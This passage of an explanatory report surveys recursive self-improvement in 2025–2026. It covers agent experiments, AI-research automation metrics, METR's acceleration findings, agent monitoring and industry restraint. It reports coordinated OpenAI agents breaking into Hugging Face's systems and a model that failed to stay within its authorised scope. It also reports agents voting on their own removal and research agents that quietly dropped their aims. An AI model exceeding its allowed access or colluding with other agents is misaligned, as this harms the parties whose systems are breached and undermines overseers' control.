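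Rehm ran 40 groups in each condition, using eight models. A group succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and no agent starved, even if the group had removed some of its members.

| Lake | Rules | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant | No laws | 52.5% |
| Abundant | Majority vote | 75.0% |
| Severe shortage | No laws | 0% |
| Severe shortage | Majority vote | 2.5% |
| Severe shortage | Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
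| Severe shortage | Majority vote, with a shared reserve of 100 units | 27.5% |
| Severe shortage | One agent makes the laws | 15.0% |

The benefit of laws under abundance is uncertain, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. In the shortage, extended reasoning and the reserve each helped 11 groups succeed. All 11 groups with extended reasoning removed members, while ten of the 11 with a reserve kept all five members and used the extra resources to feed them.

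Without that help, the agents often proposed laws that would have removed members but then voted the laws down. To find out why, Rehm varied the timing of the removal in one such law. Agents approved it in 8% of votes when a preview named the member it would remove at once, and in 55% when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. Most agents voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so not knowing what the law did cannot explain most of the difference.

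In another test, agents voted on their own removal during a severe shortage. They agreed 34% of the time with no extra instruction, 91% after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% after one about self-interest. Such large changes make it hard to infer fixed values from how these agents share a resource. Whoever writes an agent's instructions can therefore strongly influence whether it competes or cooperates.

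## How AI systems were being improved in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026 no company had disclosed an AI that built its successor alone. People and AI agents made each new model together, and the company chose which version to release. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design a possible improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that work to the training of a main model. AI agents now write much of the code and help monitor training runs. People still decide what to work on, which results to pursue, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

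This process is evolutionary by Mahoney's definition, because the model doesn't choose the tests that determine whether the company keeps it. Companies also retrain the model's weights, which stayed fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

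A few experiments let a model change more than its scaffold. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, covers work up to 21 November. In one experiment, Self-Rewriting, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights. It improved for eight consecutive rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen, but smaller models gained nothing or got worse. The survey concludes that nobody has built a complete self-improvement loop, partly because checking is so expensive. Mahoney's question of how to test a successor is therefore now a practical problem too. In one study of self-improving systems, verification took between 75% and 94% of the cost.

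### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. That figure measures the agents' working time, not what they achieved, and OpenAI does not expect research as a whole to speed up as much as its usage figures might suggest. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

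OpenAI also scores its models on an "RSI Index", which covers tasks such as repairing research software, tuning training methods and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. As 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out, OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or their weights, so 57.9% is neither a pass rate nor a measure of how close the model is to RSI. The index tests whether a model can take part in AI research, but not whether an improved model is better at making the next improvement.

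Anthropic's measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or above, and none of the measured work was at level 5.

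IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One copy of Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a second copy gave the ratings. The second copy is a weak check on the first, since both could overrate Claude's contribution in the same way. The index also measures how much work AI leads, not how fast research advances. Such measures can differ widely. At Google, according to Huxiu's November survey, AI writes over 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes go through with little human interaction.

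### Whether progress has sped up

Anthropic has a safety threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. As of September, it had found no sustained doubling. From 12 August to 29 October, it let METR examine internal data and interview its staff, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR compared the current pace with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The table compares METR's estimates, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), with earlier estimates from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with each model.

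| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR, from test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

METR's figure from test scores is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes models Anthropic has not released. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and very roughly attributes 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added about 0.8. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI still worked mostly as an assistant, with people in control, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

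In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own productivity at up to 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but even if an answer of 12 were accurate, the company as a whole could be moving only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. Even if that 55% took no time at all, the total speed-up would be only about 2.2 times. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

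A doubled pace does not show that progress sustains itself, because computing power was still growing, even if no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration found the feedback loops too weak for self-sustaining progress, but METR's findings suggest that they have since become stronger. METR warns that its index may exaggerate the gains because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

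The commentator thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

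On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The statements are consistent because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one about the company's direction. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An acceleration shows up in test scores only after it has happened, so a company that waits for a clear doubling will act late.

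### A test on unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), working outside the AI companies, tested agents' research ability in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, further money for experiments and free use of the internet. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agent could not look up their findings. The graders had spent months on the same question, so they knew it better than an ordinary reviewer would.

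The two agents did all the engineering without human help. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the authors clearly rejected both. The agents had proposed research directions close to the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small data sets they had hand-picked or made up. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They finished hours early and left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although their papers did not meet the agents' own standard.

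The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats when they needed to redesign the research. This is evidence against Mahoney's claim that an agent able to test for better work could already produce it, because AI could recognise that the work was poor but could not do better.

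Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. They acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, and that the authors knew an AI had written the submissions and may have favoured their own approach. Companies have also built stronger models since. The results are still compatible with METR's, because AI can speed up research by doing the engineering while people choose the questions. They are also compatible with the success of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which had a benchmark score to raise, because open-ended questions have no such score.

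### Goals set by training and tests

No developer has a proof that a new model keeps the goals its makers intended. Developers train a model towards the behaviour they want, test it, and decide whether the evidence is good enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case for safety on claims about likelihood, including that severe misalignment (goals or behaviour at odds with what the developers intended) is very unlikely to pervade a model without anyone knowing. Anthropic bases this claim partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on an assessment of the current ones. The report's stated limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

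Experience with earlier models is good evidence about new ones only while the new ones resemble them, and each round of recursive self-improvement would weaken that resemblance. Anthropic also has Claude review the risk assessment. This may catch mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues' worry about shared assumptions applies to it, since a fault in Claude's judgement could affect both the model being assessed and the review.

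Companies also monitor their agents at work. Anthropic had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and an online monitor checked every action before it ran. It blocked one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. This safeguard depends heavily on automated systems choosing the right transcripts for people to see. Sarma and colleagues add that research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's code, data and models, so someone who compromised one could subtly influence later AIs.

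In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the part that AI directed. These shares do not measure the whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model.

OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The check before release worked, at a commercial cost. But training had not made the model behave as intended, and OpenAI found this out only after building it. OpenAI has called for safety cases before large training runs, meaning structured arguments, with evidence, that a run will be acceptably safe. Requiring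 these would move part of the decision to before the model exists. That is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted, though a safety case gives reasons for confidence rather than a proof.

In a more serious failure in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that hundreds of agents had coordinated. They were neither obeying their developer nor competing with each other for resources. The selection argument concerns rivalry among AIs, so it does not cover this danger. Agents that work well together can do more harm than the same number of rivals, and a company that runs thousands of copies of one model has already created the conditions for cooperation.

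### Competition and restraint

The existing rivalry is mainly between companies. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the unconditional pledge in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, in which the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. In June Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development that several laboratories in several countries could verify, arguing that a pause by one company would only change who was ahead.

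Companies also restrained themselves that year. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators. President Trump called fears about the risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules. At the end of the month he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It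 has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing.

Restricting one model can leave most AI research going, according to OpenAI's data. On 7 August, OpenAI placed extra restrictions on Astra, its most capable model, because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, and this offset about 85% of the fall. Such a restriction may still be worthwhile if the restricted model is the dangerous one. OpenAI concludes that any discussion of slowing down must also cover what happens to the freed computing power.

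The companies also made conflicting statements about the pace of AI development. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI described its faster research on the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. METR found that Anthropic's pace doubled in the autumn when Amodei made his appeal. This shows that wanting a slower race has not yet been enough to slow it. It does not prove Amodei insincere, since most of the acceleration came before his appeal and an agreement that others might join takes time.

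ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Conitzer's stag hunt depends on each side having reliable information about the other, and redaction withholds some of it. Companies could compromise by giving access to outside evaluators who keep the technical details secret, provided that rivals trust the evaluators.

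New competitors have also entered. Conitzer lists four young companies working on RSI: Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. The Japanese company Sakana AI presented its new RSI laboratory as a chance for Japan to regain a place at the frontier without spending as much as larger rivals. If better algorithms can replace some computing power, more organisations can join the race, and an agreement among the largest companies will cover less of it.

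This competition affects which AIs survive, because companies drop models that fall behind. Companies still select models through testing, and customers through what they choose to use, as in the domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe. But the people who run the tests are now under more pressure, with less time for each model, more AI-written work to review, and rivals who may release first.

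### Arguments for building it and for stopping

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive, writes that he has lost sleep over the dangers. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and create abundance, and thinks these benefits outweigh the risks. He also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help build it. He argues that the same methods can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have developed systems that automatically search for surprising abilities and weaknesses in a model so that developers can fix them.

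Much of the argument depends on the claim of inevitability, which turns a reason for caution into a reason to take part. The claim is hard to test, and developers can help make it true if they all reason this way. The argument about safety has better evidence, since automated researchers have already reduced known failures. Conitzer doubts that people can hand over alignment research entirely. He argues that building the AI that does the research would then be their last alignment work, and they would have to get it right without a clear idea of what might follow. He calls relying on this plan a "Hail Mary", though better than having no such process.

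Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His resignation brought the dispute to wide public attention a few days before Amodei's appeal. His warning carries some weight because he had seen the work from inside, although colleagues with the same access chose to stay.

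David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, opposes the research itself. Speaking about a workshop on RSI at ICLR, another leading AI conference, he told the online magazine Foom that the research was "unconscionable" and that his field was treating RSI like an obscure mathematical problem. The workshop's organisers expected more than 500 people. One of them, Mingchen Zhuge, agreed that they could have emphasised safety more, but said that RSI was at an early stage and that they wanted to encourage a broad range of methods. METR's later findings make that reply less reassuring, at least for the large laboratories.

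In a radio interview summarised in *David Krueger on AI*, from Chicago's Morning Answer, Krueger objected that companies were gradually removing people from the process and letting AI decide what the next AI should be like. People still set the direction at Anthropic and OpenAI, so his description does not yet fit them. But neither company has said what evidence would make it keep people in that role if a rival's AI did the job faster alone.
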